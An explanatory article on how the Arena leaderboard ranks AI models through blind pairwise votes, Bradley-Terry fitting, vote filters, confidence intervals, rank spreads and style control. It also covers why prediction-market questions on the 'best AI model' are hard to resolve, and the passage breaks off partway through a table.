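# How leaderboards decide which AI model is best on a given date, and why forecasting questions about it are hard to resolve

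## What it means to call a model the best on a given date

An AI leaderboard is a public table that ranks AI models by a score. Most of these are large language models, which are programs that are trained on very large amounts of text and write answers to typed requests, called prompts. Companies release new models so often that the statement "this model is the best" needs a date to be true or false. People also forecast, and bet money on, which company will hold first place on a given day.

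Many leaderboards use benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with a fixed scoring method. Developers typically give a model sample prompts and compare its output with the correct answers (SiliconANGLE, 2026). MMLU, a widely used benchmark, consists of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, and a model's score is the share it answers correctly.

*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) sorts benchmarks by whether their questions are fixed or freshly supplied, and by whether grading relies on a correct answer or somebody's preference. MMLU has fixed questions and an answer key. The programming contests on the website Codeforces supply new problems every week, also with definite right answers. MT-Bench has fixed questions but no key, so GPT-4, an OpenAI model, grades the answers in place of a human judge. Tests with fixed questions and a key are cheap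 to run and anyone can repeat them, which helps explain why they are the most common kind. But their questions can leak into the text that later models train on, and then a high score partly measures memory. A key also can't cover requests that have no single right answer, such as one for a polite letter to a landlord.

Arena is a public website that combines fresh questions with human preference. It opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, later became LMArena, and was renamed Arena in January 2026.

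### Votes, indexes and vendor claims

A claim that a model is the best can be based on votes, an index of benchmark scores, or a statement by the company that made the model.

Arena is the main site for voting on models. A visitor types any prompt, and the site shows answers from two unnamed models side by side. The visitor can vote for the better answer, choose "tie" or "both are bad", or keep chatting until one model does better. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. Each such comparison is called a battle. Visitors can also compare two models they pick by name, but according to Arena's *FAQ*, those votes do not count towards the rankings. Arena uses a statistical method, the Bradley-Terry model, to turn all the wins and losses from battles into one strength score for each AI model.

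Chiang and colleagues asked people to compare pairs of answers because thousands of strangers can more easily pick the better of two answers than apply the same marking scale. They report that the crowd's votes agreed well with those of expert raters. But the resulting score only places a model relative to the other entrants. The first leaderboard, published in *Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Sheng and colleagues, 2023), ranked nine models on 4,700 votes from about one week. First place went to Vicuna-13b, a model from LMSYS, the research group that ran the site. The ranking was honest, but it covered only openly available models. GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that March, was only then entering the battles, so the table would have misled anyone who read it as a ranking of every chatbot in existence on 1 May 2023.

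An aggregate index uses benchmarks instead of voters. Its publisher runs each model through several benchmarks and combines the scores into a single number, usually some kind of average. The result is repeatable, and the publisher can have it ready soon after a model's release. But the ranking depends on how the publisher weights the benchmarks, and more than one weighting can be reasonable. Suppose model A scores 90 in mathematics and 60 in coding, while model B scores 74 in both. With equal weights, A leads by 75 to 74. If coding counts double, B leads by 74 to 70.

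The last route is the vendor claim, a statement by a model's maker about how it compares with rivals, typically in a launch announcement. These claims often rely on one of the other routes. According to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026), companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google routinely cite their Arena rankings when they launch a model. Such a citation can be accurate but selective, because the maker chooses which results and competitors to include, and a company that leads on four of twenty tests can report only those four.

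### Arena's growth from a student project to a company

Wei-Lin Chiang and Anastasios Angelopoulos were doctoral students at the University of California, Berkeley, when Chatbot Arena opened in April 2023. Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor and co-founder of the software company Databricks, advised them. The site was one of several projects at LMSYS and outgrew the others. LMSYS's *Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena* (2024) gave independence and long-term growth as the reasons for moving it to its own web address. The founders incorporated it as a company in April 2025.

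The leaderboard collected 4,700 votes in its first week, and by January 2024 it had about 240,000 from some 90,000 people. Angelopoulos reports in *$100M in eight months* that by June 2026 it had more than 82 million votes and 700 million conversations, with over 10 million visitors a month.

Investors put $100 million into the company in May 2025 and another $150 million in January 2026. SiliconANGLE reported that the second round valued it at $1.7 billion, three times its valuation seven months earlier. In September 2025 the company, then still called LMArena, launched a paid service that gives customers detailed evaluations of their models based on visitors' feedback, with samples of the underlying data and agreed delivery dates. The service's annualized revenue reached $30 million by December and $100 million by the following June. The Next Web notes that customers pay for what they use,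 so the income behind the second figure may not recur as subscription income would.

Arena's customers are largely the companies whose models it ranks. Arena lists them only by type, as enterprises, model labs and developers. Zhang's *LMArena*, a company profile for the investment firm Contrary's research arm, describes AI model providers as the primary customers, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta. These providers use Arena to compare their models publicly and to test unreleased ones confidentially. Visitors' votes and prompts therefore both publicize the labs' models and help the labs decide what to release. Arena's *How It Works* tells visitors that the company shares some of their feedback with model developers.

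Credit-rating agencies have a similar conflict of interest, since the firms that issue bonds pay for the ratings. Arena's conflict is milder in one respect, because a place on the public leaderboard is free and customers pay for analysis. When it launched the paid service, the company promised to evaluate every model by the same method regardless of commercial interest, to reserve a sizable part of the battles for publicly available and open models, and to keep key datasets public. Outsiders can only partly check these promises, because Arena releases only a portion of its voting data, which is enough to examine the method but not to recompute the whole table.

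### Forecasting questions and one-dollar contracts

A forecasting question asks about a future event and states in advance what will count as each answer. Some forecasters answer with a probability, while others trade contracts on a prediction market. The law firm Steptoe describes the usual contract as paying $1 if the event happens and nothing if it does not. Traders bet against one another rather than against the house, as they would at a traditional sportsbook.

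The fixed payout lets people read a price as a probability. The buyer of a 30-cent "Yes" contract on a company gains 70 cents if the company comes first and loses 30 cents if it doesn't, so over many such bets the buyer breaks even if the event happens three times in ten. A trader who puts the chance at 45% will buy, which pushes the price up, while one who puts it at 10% will take the opposite side and push it down. When these pressures balance, the price is a rough summary of what the traders think, weighted by how much money each is willing to risk. Fees, a shortage of traders, and having money tied up until the payout can all pull the price away from what anyone believes the probability to be.

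For a "which company" question, the market can offer a separate yes-or-no contract for each candidate. If exactly one contract can resolve "Yes", the "Yes" prices should add up to about a dollar.

Resolution is the official decision on how a forecasting question came out. The resolution source is the page or document that the rules name as deciding it, and the check time is the date and hour at which the source is read. The check time matters because a leaderboard, unlike a final football score, keeps changing as new votes and models arrive, so two readings on the same day can differ.

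Prediction markets can resolve the same question differently even when millions of people watched the event. Before the Super Bowl of February 2026, traders on two large prediction markets, Kalshi and Polymarket, exchanged about $57 million in contracts on who would perform at the game. During Bad Bunny's halftime show, the rapper Cardi B danced and mouthed lyrics in the background without a microphone. Polymarket decided that her presence on stage was a performance and resolved the question as "Yes". Under Kalshi's rules, dancing or appearing on stage did not count without singing or playing an instrument, but the company judged it unclear whether she had sung. It froze trading and paid both sides at the last traded price, 26 cents for each "Yes" and 74 cents for each "No". One trader who had bet on "Yes" complained to the federal regulator and asked for roughly $3,700.

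So a trader in such a contract is betting on both the event and the operator's reading of the rules, and the price combines the two. Steptoe advises operators to define the key terms, name the authoritative source and test the wording against unusual cases before trading opens.

### One invented question and its many readings

The question "Which company will have the best AI model on 31 December?" would be hard to resolve because "best" is undefined, even though most people would feel that they understand it.

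Which model is best depends on what is measured, and Arena's leaderboard has included more than one measure almost from the start. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (2023) introduced a version that gave each model three scores: a rating from 42,000 votes, an MT-Bench score and an MMLU score. Readers could sort by any of them. In the autumn of 2026 Arena's site listed fourteen rankings, with separate ones for text, web development, search, documents and several kinds of image and video work, so a company could lead a video ranking without having entered the text one.

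A model's rank also depends on who judges it. Arena's voters are self-selected, and in the data to January 2024, 77% of the conversations were in English. A rival leaderboard, SEAL Showdown from the data-labelling company Scale AI, also uses votes, but from its own pool of contributors in more than 100 countries. Bloomberg Government's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025) reports that SEAL Showdown was designed to rank models separately for different regions, professions and age groups. A model could come first with software developers in California and third with teachers in Brazil, and both results would be sound. Tests with an answer key don't need voters, but the people who write them still decide which abilities count.

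"Have" and "model" are also ambiguous. A company has unreleased models, and the question doesn't exclude them. It may also offer a model in several variants, such as a quick one and a slower one that uses more computation per answer, and only the slower one may be good enough to lead. Even "company" can be disputed. Vicuna, which led in May 2023, was made by an academic group that further trained Meta's LLaMA model on conversations shared by users. Meta could claim some of the credit for that first place, or it might be more accurate to say that no company held it.

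A date is ambiguous without a time zone, because 31 December ends in Auckland eighteen hours before it ends in New York, and a new model can enter the table in between. Two models can also share first place. Under the ranking rule that Chiang and colleagues set out, models that tie for best both get rank 1, but the question allows only one winner. Steptoe mentions the same difficulty in sport, where Peyton Manning and Steve McNair shared the National Football League's award for most valuable player in 2003. The source's web address can also change while a long-running question is open. Arena's changed in September 2024 and again in January 2026, when Arena dropped the "LM" from its name.

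Fourteen rankings, two possible rules on unreleased models and two time zones make 56 different questions, even before considering ties or variants. A careful writer would pick one, such as "Which company's publicly available model will have the highest score on Arena's text leaderboard at 12:00 UTC on 31 December, with alphabetical order of company names deciding ties?" Anyone could resolve that in a minute if the page is available. But the question is only about a score on one leaderboard at one moment, so a forecaster who is sure that one company makes the best model for every purpose she cares about might still be right to bet on another.

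## How Arena's text leaderboard ranked models in November 2026

Gemini 4 Carbon, a Google model, ranked first on Arena's text leaderboard for the week ending 22 November 2026, with a score of 1527. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, was seven points behind. The top ten below comes from *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary of Arena's rankings by the Chinese technology site IT之家. The word after each model's name shows how much reasoning it was set to do before answering.

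| Place | AI model | Company | Score | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon (High) | Google | 1527 ± 10 | 4,262 |
| 2 | Gemini 4 Argon (High) | Google | 1520 ± 5 | 27,193 |
| 3 | Gemini 4 Neon (High) | Google | 1513 ± 9 | 5,555 |
| 4 | Muse Wonder (Max) | Meta | 1511 ± 6 | 16,158 |
| 5 | Claude Opus 5.5 (High) | Anthropic | 1506 ± 6 | 18,286 |
| 6 | Claude Fable 5 (High) | Anthropic | 1504 ± 4 | 45,315 |
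| 7 | Claude Fable 5.2 (Max) | Anthropic | 1503 ± 9 | 5,216 |
| 8 | Claude Opus 4.6 (High) | Anthropic | 1503 ± 3 | 84,188 |
| 9 | Claude Fable 5.1 (Max) | Anthropic | 1503 ± 5 | 22,408 |
| 10 | Claude Opus 4.7 (High) | Anthropic | 1501 ± 4 | 64,074 |

This is the default table, which corrects for the length and formatting of answers. Only 26 points separate first place from tenth, so on Arena's scale, first-place Carbon should win about 54% of its battles against tenth-place Claude Opus 4.7.

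### From a battle to a usable vote

When a visitor sends a prompt in battle mode, Arena's software picks two models to answer it. It picks again after each vote, even if the visitor stays in the same chat. Under the policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, every publicly available model normally has about the same chance of being picked. At least one of the two models must be public, and at least 20% of battles must be between two public models. A new model joins the leaderboard once its score has settled, which takes at least 1,000 votes.

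Arena used to pick pairs less evenly. In their 2024 paper, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues described a rule that favoured whichever pair would gain the most precision from one more vote. That rule sends more votes to closely matched models, whose order is most in doubt.

Arena excludes some votes from the ranking. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) describes two large filters, both of which the company strengthened in July 2025. The first limits how many votes Arena keeps on each of the most frequent 0.5% of prompts, which discards about 10% of all votes. The second uses a language model to find conversations in which the visitor tries to learn which model is answering, for example by asking "What is your name?" Arena removes these votes, fewer than 4% of the total, because a vote isn't blind if the visitor knows the model's identity.

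Arena added smaller filters that autumn. One removes requests for images that people sent to the text leaderboard by mistake. Another removes votes from people whose voting patterns are statistically unusual, which guards against both manipulation and carelessness. A third removes the rare battles in which a model was paired with itself because the site was briefly serving it through two connections at once. In January 2026 Arena rebuilt the whole process to apply the filters more consistently, and reported that the rankings barely changed.

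De-duplication also affects what the leaderboard measures. If ten thousand visitors paste in the same riddle from social media, de-duplication limits their effect on the ranking, which could otherwise outweigh that of thousands of different requests. This seems sensible for a table that people read as a general ranking, but it means the score is not a plain count of what visitors preferred. One could argue that all the riddle votes should count, because they are real votes on what people wanted to ask that week.

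A model's vote count can fall. Carbon had 4,273 votes in the previous week's edition of IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026) and 4,262 on 22 November. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 187 votes over the same week. Presumably Arena reapplies its filters to old votes, and for these models it removed more votes than visitors added.

### The Bradley-Terry model

Ranking models by the share of battles they win would make a model that faces mostly strong opponents look worse than it is. Comparing every pair directly isn't practical either. Arena (2026) counted 9,241,799 votes and 427 models on 22 November, an average of about 100 votes for each of the 90,951 possible pairs. Many pairs can never have met, since Arena retired some models years before others existed.

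The Bradley-Terry model solves this by assuming that the difference between two models' strength scores determines how often one beats the other. If A has score a and B has score b, then:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((b − a) / 400))

Two models with equal scores each win half the time. A model with a 100-point lead wins 64% of the time, and one with a 400-point lead wins 91% of the time. These rates depend only on the difference between the scores, so adding 50 points to every score would not change them.

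The 400 comes from chess ratings. Arena multiplies the fitted strengths by 400 and adds 1000 to put them in the familiar range, which it calls "purely cosmetic". Chiang, Zheng and colleagues write the formula with powers of e instead of powers of 10, so one unit of strength in their version equals about 174 points (400 divided by the natural logarithm of 10) instead of 400.

To find the scores, Arena uses maximum likelihood. Its software searches for the set of scores under which the votes that people actually cast were most probable. In practice it maximizes this sum over all the votes:

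w × [h × log(p) + (1 − h) × log(1 − p)]

Here p is the formula's probability that the first model wins, and h is 1 if that model won and 0 if it lost. The weight w is 1 for every vote in the simplest version. A vote adds little to the total if the formula considered its result likely, and a lot if the result was surprising. The chosen scores are those that make the total smallest.

For a tie, h is ½. Chiang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *New models & Elo system update*, describe this as counting half a win and half a loss. This rule is convenient but slightly awkward, because the formula's probabilities for a win and a loss already add up to 1, which leaves no room for a tie. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) discusses models that do predict ties. In Rao and Kupper's model, a voter declares a tie whenever the difference between two answers falls below some threshold,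 and the data determine that threshold.

Arena also publishes a version of the table that leaves out ties, which shows how much the half-win rule matters. In mid-November, Carbon had 3,309 votes in that version instead of 4,273, so about 23% of its votes were ties. Leaving out ties widens the gaps between scores, because each tie pulls two models' scores closer together. The gap between first and hundredth place grew from 87 points to 113. The top of the table barely changed. Carbon's lead over Argon went from four points to three, and the first eight models stayed in the same order.

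### A worked example with three models

Suppose that three invented models, A, B and C, have each met the other two in 100 battles.

| Pair | First model wins | Second model wins | Ties | Result with ties split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 50 | 30 | 20 | 60 to 40 |
| B against C | 55 | 35 | 10 | 60 to 40 |
| A against C | 48 | 28 | 24 | 60 to 40 |

Taken alone, a 60–40 result corresponds to a lead of about 70 points. If A leads B by that much and B leads C by the same amount, A should lead C by about 141 points and win 69 of their 100 battles, but it won only 60. No set of three scores can match all three results, so the fitted scores can only approximate them.

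When every vote has the same weight, the best compromise is the set of scores for which the formula predicts as many total wins for each model as it actually got. A won 120 battles, B won 100 and C won 80. The scores that reproduce those totals are 1047 for A, 1000 for B and 953 for C. With these scores, the formula predicts that A wins 56.7 battles against B and 63.3 against C, for a total of 120. It predicts that B wins 43.3 against A and 56.7 against C, for a total of 100. The remaining 80 predicted wins go to C.

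The log-likelihood of all 300 votes, using natural logarithms, is −202.6 for these scores. It is −203.8 for the more spread-out scores of 1070, 1000 and 930, and −207.9 if all three models get the same score. Values closer to zero mean a better fit, so these scores fit the votes best of the three sets.

A's lead over B is 47 points here, although it would be 70 based on their own battles alone, because the results against C lowered it. On the real leaderboard, a model's lead can therefore change because of battles it took no part in. Carbon's lead over Argon grew from four points to seven in the week to 22 November, while Carbon's vote count fell slightly. Argon's vote count rose by 6,414 in the same week, and its score fell by two points.

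### Why Arena stopped using the chess method

Arena's scores look like chess ratings because Arena first calculated them with the Elo system, which is used in chess. Elo uses the same formula for the probability of winning, but it updates the ratings after every game. The winner's rating rises by K × (1 − p) points and the loser's drops by the same number, where p is the winner's predicted probability of winning and K is a constant that sets how fast ratings change.

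This makes the order of the games matter. Suppose models A and B both start at 1000, K is 32, and each wins one vote. If A wins first, it rises to 1016 and B falls to 984. Because B is now rated lower, its win earns 17.5 points instead of 16, and it finishes at 1001.5 to A's 998.5. If B wins first, the final ratings are reversed, so the model that won last leads in either case.

This is reasonable for chess players, who improve and decline, so a recent game is better evidence of their skill than an old one. But Chiang, Li and colleagues argued in December 2023 that most AI models don't change once released, so an old vote is as informative as a new one. They also argued that Arena has the full record of battles, so it can fit ratings to all of them at once and doesn't need to update after each one.

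The team had tried to use Elo, but ratings jumped around with a large K and new models climbed too slowly with a small one. Combining results from 1,000 random orderings of the votes made the scores stable, but the confidence intervals were too wide because they included noise from the ordering. The Bradley-Terry fit removed that noise and hardly changed the rankings.

The new method assumes that each model stays the same, so Arena had to split models that had changed. It had been counting two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4, from March and June 2023, as one model. Once they were split, the March version scored 1201 and the June version 1152. Chiang, Li and colleagues offered three possible explanations for the gap. The visitors or their prompts might have changed over the summer, the March version had never faced the models that arrived after July, or people might really have preferred it. The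 team put the March version back on the site and collected another 1,000 votes, and it still did well. That counts against the explanation that it had missed the newer models, but it doesn't show why voters preferred the older version.

### What a seven-point lead is worth

With a gap of seven points, the formula gives Carbon a 51.0% chance of beating Argon in a battle that doesn't end in a tie, so a visitor who used both models for a month would be unlikely to notice the difference.

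If two models are equally good, each decisive vote between them is like a coin toss, and the share of n such votes that one model wins will fall within 0.98/√n of one half about 95% of the time. An edge of one percentage point falls outside that range only when n reaches about 9,500. Even with that many votes, the test would miss the edge about half the time, and an 80% chance of detecting it would take some 19,300 decisive votes. Because 23% of votes are ties, getting 9,500 decisive votes would take more than 12,000 battles between these two models alone. On 22 November, Carbon had 4,262 votes against all its opponents combined.

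Arena can do somewhat better than this because it also uses Carbon's battles with other models to estimate Carbon's strength. Near a 50% win rate, one percentage point corresponds to about seven points of score. With 4,262 votes, chance alone can shift a win rate by about 1.5 percentage points in either direction, or roughly ten points of score, which is almost exactly the ±10 in the table.

The errors in the two scores are roughly independent, so combining them puts Carbon's lead over Argon at seven points, plus or minus eleven. That means there is about an 89% chance that Carbon really is the stronger model for Arena's voters and prompts.

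### Confidence intervals and reweighting

In July 2025 Arena changed how it calculates the intervals and how much each battle counts. Until then it had calculated the intervals with the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws a new set of votes at random from the real ones, with some votes repeated and others left out, and fits the scores again each time. The spread of the results shows how much the scores depend on which votes happened to arrive. The method is sound, but it takes a lot of computing with millions of votes.

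The replacement is a formula, so Arena calls the intervals "closed form". It accounts for both how sharply the likelihood falls as a score moves away from its best-fitting value and how much individual votes scatter around the predictions. Arena found that the formula and the bootstrap gave nearly identical intervals. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues had recommended this type of interval in 2024, after simulations in which such intervals were narrower than the bootstrap's on large samples.

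LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, which introduces the open-source program behind the leaderboard, includes a small example using data released in July 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro has a score of 1124.07 and a variance of 10.85. Its 95% interval extends 1.96 times the square root of the variance, or 6.46 points, on either side of the score, from 1117.61 to 1130.53. An earlier preview of the same model has about six times the variance, so its interval is about two and a half times as wide. In general, halving an interval takes four times as many votes.

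The other change is that Arena now weights each battle in inverse proportion to how often that pair of models has met. Some pairs dominate the data because new models start with few votes and retired ones can't collect any more. If one pair has met 1,000 times and another 100 times, a vote on the second pair counts ten times as much, so the two pairs have equal influence on the scores. This weight is the w in the likelihood above.

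This weighting makes the ranking less precise, because when 100 votes count as much as 1,000, chance variation in those 100 affects it more. Arena said at the time that this would widen the intervals and leave more models tied.

Arena claims on its policy page that the reweighting keeps scores unbiased however the site chooses which models to pair. This claim is reasonable for pairing, provided that every pair is compared at least sometimes. But reweighting can't correct for changes in who votes or what they ask. The intervals don't cover such changes either, since they reflect only random variation among voters and prompts like those already collected.

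Scores often change soon after a model is listed. Arena (2026) listed the new Gemini 4 Neon at 1518 on 18 November, three points behind second place. Four days later, its score was 1512 or 1513, depending on the page. That drop is well within the score's interval of nine points either way, so the model itself need not have changed.

### Raw rank and rank spread

Arena's last step is to turn scores into ranks, and it now publishes two kinds. The raw rank is a model's position when the table is sorted by score. No two models share a raw rank, even if their scores differ by only a tenth of a point. In the table above, three Claude models share a displayed score of 1503 but rank seventh, eighth and ninth, because the sorting uses decimals that the table doesn't show. Arena's own page for 22 November listed Claude Fable 5.2 eighth, at 1502, whereas the IT之家 table has it seventh.

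The rank spread gives the best and worst places that a model could hold. Arena defines the two ends like this:

Best rank = 1 + the number of models whose interval lies entirely above this model's interval

Worst rank = 1 + the number of other models whose interval reaches higher than the bottom of this model's interval

The best rank imagines that the model deserves the top of its own interval while everyone else deserves the bottom of theirs, and the worst rank imagines the reverse. Carbon's interval runs from 1517 to 1537. No other model's interval lies entirely above that, so its best rank is 1. Two other intervals reach above 1517, those of Argon and Neon, so its worst rank is 3. Muse Wonder's interval stops at exactly 1517, at least in rounded numbers. The same calculation for the first four models gives:

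| AI model | Interval | Best rank | Worst rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1517 to 1537 | 1 | 3 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 1515 to 1525 | 1 | 4 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1504 to 1522 | 1 | 10 |
| Muse Wonder | 1505 to 1517 | 1 | 9 |

All six Anthropic models in the top ten have a best rank of 3 because the intervals for Carbon and Argon lie above theirs.

Rounding can shift these results by one place. Arena published its own rank spreads for the week before, and the same arithmetic on that week's rounded scores matches Arena's spread of 1 to 3 for Carbon. But it gives 1 to 2 for Argon, where Arena has 1 to 3, and 1 to 7 for Muse Wonder, where Arena has 1 to 8.

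Four models from two companies could have been first on 22 November. All four would have shared first place under the 2024 paper's rule, which reported only the best rank, but Carbon alone led by raw rank. Both rankings are valid, so anyone writing a betting contract on the leader has to specify which column decides it.

The rank spread is sometimes too cautious, because two intervals can overlap even when the gap between the scores is larger than chance would easily explain. Carbon was 16 points ahead of Muse Wonder, and the uncertainty in that gap is only about 12 points if the two errors are independent. A direct test of the gap would therefore rule Muse Wonder out of first place, but its rank spread still includes first place.

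Arena also says that two models are tied if their rank spreads overlap, which is an even looser definition. In the mid-November table, Carbon's spread was 1 to 3 and Claude Opus 5.5's was 3 to 10, so they were tied by this definition because both spreads include third place. Yet their intervals did not overlap, since Carbon's began at 1516 and Opus 5.5's ended at 1513.

In another respect, the spread is too narrow. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues based their ranking on a wider region designed to contain every model's true strength at once, 95% of the time. Arena-Rank instead produces a separate interval for each model, with a 5% chance of missing that model's true strength. Among 427 models, about 21 intervals can be expected to miss, and the table doesn't show which ones.

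### One strength for each model

Everything so far depends on the assumption that a single number can describe how good a model is. That is plainly a simplification, since one model may write better code and another better letters. Arena (2026) also ranks the models on software and IT prompts alone, with about 3.1 million votes. Carbon was first there too on 22 November, but by one point instead of seven. (Its score of 1549 in that category doesn't mean that it is better at software than at everything else. Each category has its own fit, so only the gaps within a category have a meaning.)

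If a model's strengths vary by topic, its overall score is a kind of average over the prompts people happened to send, which can still be useful. Models are harder to rank when voters prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, which can happen even if no voter is confused. Suppose prompts come in three equally common kinds. For code, voters rank the models A, B, C from best to worst. For letters they rank them B, C, A, and for factual questions C, A, B. Then A beats B on code and facts, B beats C on code and letters, and C beats A on letters and facts. Each model wins one matchup by two to one and loses the other by the same margin.

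The Bradley-Terry formula can't represent this, because if A scores higher than B, and B scores higher than C, then A must score higher than C. Under the formula, A must also beat C at least as often as A beats B, and at least as often as B beats C, a property called strong stochastic transitivity.

If C instead beat A by 60–40 in the worked example, while A still beat B and B still beat C by 60–40, each model would have exactly 100 wins in 200 battles and a score of 1000. The formula would then predict an even contest for every pair, although every pair has a clear favourite. Someone choosing between A and B would conclude from the table that the choice makes no difference, even though voters prefer A three times out of five.

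When there is a cycle, the ranking also depends on which models met most often. If A and B had met 200 times instead of 100, with A winning 120, the fit without reweighting would put A at 1014, C at 1000 and B at 986. A would rank first because it had played more of its games against B, the model it usually beats. Reweighting halves the weight of each vote between A and B, which makes the three models equal again.

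It is hard to tell how common cycles are among the leading models, because the leaderboard shows only scores, which can't reveal a cycle. Detecting one requires the results for each pair of models, and a win rate based on 100 votes is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way. That is precise enough to show a strong cycle, but not a mild one among models as close as the present top ten. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues point out that the scores' confidence intervals remain valid even if the Bradley-Terry assumption is false. But in that case the intervals are for the best-fitting scores, which may rank two models differently from their head-to-head results.

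Reweighting can't correct for changes in the list of models. Suppose a fourth model, D, joins and performs exactly like B, as a slightly updated version from the same company might. A then beats two opponents and loses to one, while C beats one and loses to two. With every pair given equal weight, A rises to 1017, B and D stay at 1000, and C falls to 983. A is about 35 points ahead of C, even though voters still choose C over A in 60 battles out of 100.

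## How GPT-5 was first with style control and not without it in August 2025

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, and Arena added it to the text leaderboard the same day. A week later CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, reported that GPT-5 with a high level of reasoning ranked first on Arena in every category. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #61* also reported that it led the text leaderboard. But Polymarket paid out on Google and Kalshi on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro when their markets on August's best AI model closed at the end of the month, according to DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November's best AI model* (2026).

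Both the reports and the payouts were correct, because Arena published two versions of the table. GPT-5 led the default version, which used style control to adjust scores for the length and formatting of answers. In the version without style control, Gemini 2.5 Pro had 1471 points and GPT-5 had 1462.

### Launch day on the market

Polymarket asked which company would have the best AI model at the end of August. The rules, reproduced in Accrue's *Which company has best AI model end of August?*, used the Arena score "with the style control off" at noon New York time on 31 August. Traders exchanged about $7.5 million. Struct's *Will Google have the top AI model on August 31?* lists 3,554 traders in the Google contract alone.

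Google's price rose from about 25 cents to about 80 when GPT-5 came out. The earlier price implied a three-in-four chance that another company would lead, presumably OpenAI with its new model. But GPT-5 scored nine points short of first place without style control, which was the ranking the market used. The scores are enough to explain the jump, though traders may also have expected Google to release Gemini 3 within weeks, as some commentators thought. Anyone who looked only at the default table, which applied style control, would have seen GPT-5 in first place and might have thought Google's contract was far too expensive.

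The remaining 20 cents also made sense. A model with a nine-point lead wins about 51.3% of decisive battles, and a new model's score can easily move that far in three weeks. Arena listed GPT-5 on its release day, so its first score must have come from votes cast before the release. OpenAI could also have won with a different model, and on 15 August Arena added three more GPT-5 variants to the text leaderboard. None of them changed the outcome, and the OpenAI contract ended at zero. At least one trader listed in Accrue's *Will OpenAi have the top AI model on August 31?* had paid an average of 52 cents a share for it.

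Style control probably became the leaderboard's default shortly before GPT-5 appeared, but the exact date is unclear. An automated copy of the leaderboard in Cherry AI's *Model Leaderboard* (2025), dated 12 June, still sorted models by unadjusted rank and gave the style-controlled rank in a second column. One model from Elon Musk's company xAI was joint third without style control and eighth with it. The copy may have lagged behind Arena's own site, so the default could have changed earlier.

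GPT-5 soon lost its lead in the default table. By mid-October, LMArena's *Leaderboard Overview* had Gemini 2.5 Pro first at 1451, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 five points behind.

### How the adjustment works

The ordinary Bradley-Terry formula predicts a vote from the difference between two strength scores. Style control adds four terms to that difference:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄))

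Here a and b are the strengths of the two AI models. Each z measures how much A's answer differs from B's in one feature of style, and the γ (gamma) in front of it is the weight of that feature in people's votes. The four features are the answer's length and how many headers, bold passages and lists it has. Because the formula uses powers of e, one unit of strength is about 174 points on Arena's scale.

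LMSYS's *Does style matter?*, which introduced the method in August 2024, measures length in tokens, the words and pieces of words that a language model reads and writes. The z for length starts out as:

(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

Dividing by the sum makes the difference proportional. A 20-token gap gives 0.02 when the answers are 520 and 500 tokens long, but 0.33 when they are 40 and 20. (The length-controlled version of AlpacaEval, an automatic benchmark, starts from the plain difference and would treat the two cases alike.) LMSYS then rescales each feature so that the weights can be compared.

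A single maximum-likelihood fit estimates both the strengths and the weights. If people tend to vote for the longer answer no matter which model wrote it, the length weight comes out positive, and models that write long answers get lower strengths than under the plain formula.

Length mattered far more than formatting. In August 2024 its weight was 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. If the rescaling divides by the standard deviation, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer than the other gets a bonus of about 43 points, which would raise its chance of winning an otherwise even contest from 50% to 56%. An increase of one standard deviation in all three formatting features would add only about 13 points in total.

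### An example in which the leader changes

Suppose two models, A and B, are compared 1,000 times. To keep the arithmetic short, we treat length as the only feature of style. The variable z is 1 when A's answer is longer and −1 when B's is longer.

| Longer answer | Battles | A wins | B wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's | 800 | 440 | 360 |
| B's | 200 | 80 | 120 |
| Total | 1,000 | 520 | 480 |

A won 52% of the votes, so the ordinary formula puts it 14 points ahead. But A also wrote the longer answer in four battles out of five. In those battles it won 55% of the time, which corresponds to a lead of 34.9 points. When B's answer was longer, A won only 40% of the time, which corresponds to being 70.4 points behind. With style control, the first figure is A's lead in strength plus the bonus for length, and the second is the same lead minus the bonus:

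lead + bonus = 34.9

lead − bonus = −70.4

The solution is a bonus of about 53 points and a lead of about −18, so B is now about 18 points ahead on the same votes.

None of these battles had two answers of equal length. The adjusted scores predict that B would win about 52.6% of the time if the answers were equally long. This prediction depends on the assumption that length gives every model the same bonus.

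The example also depends on each model sometimes writing the longer answer. If A's answer had been longer all 1,000 times, it would be impossible to separate A's strength from the bonus for length using these battles alone, and the bonus would have to be estimated from other models' battles. The real leaderboard relies a good deal on other models' battles, because it fits one length weight to the votes on hundreds of models.

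The reversal in August 2025 implies that Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers were, on balance, longer or more heavily formatted than GPT-5's. Chen, Chiang and colleagues, in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, estimated the length weight at 0.238 in April 2025, which is about 41 points per standard deviation on the same assumption as before. An average length difference of little more than a fifth of a standard deviation would therefore be enough to cancel a nine-point lead.

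### The first results, from August 2024

LMSYS introduced style control partly because people wondered why GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, ranked so high, and why Anthropic's Claude models ranked lower than their users' experience suggested. Style control moved GPT-4o-mini down and the Claude models up. The ranks below allow ties, and the last column covers only prompts that LMSYS classed as hard.

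| AI model | Rank on all prompts, before → after | Rank on hard prompts, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
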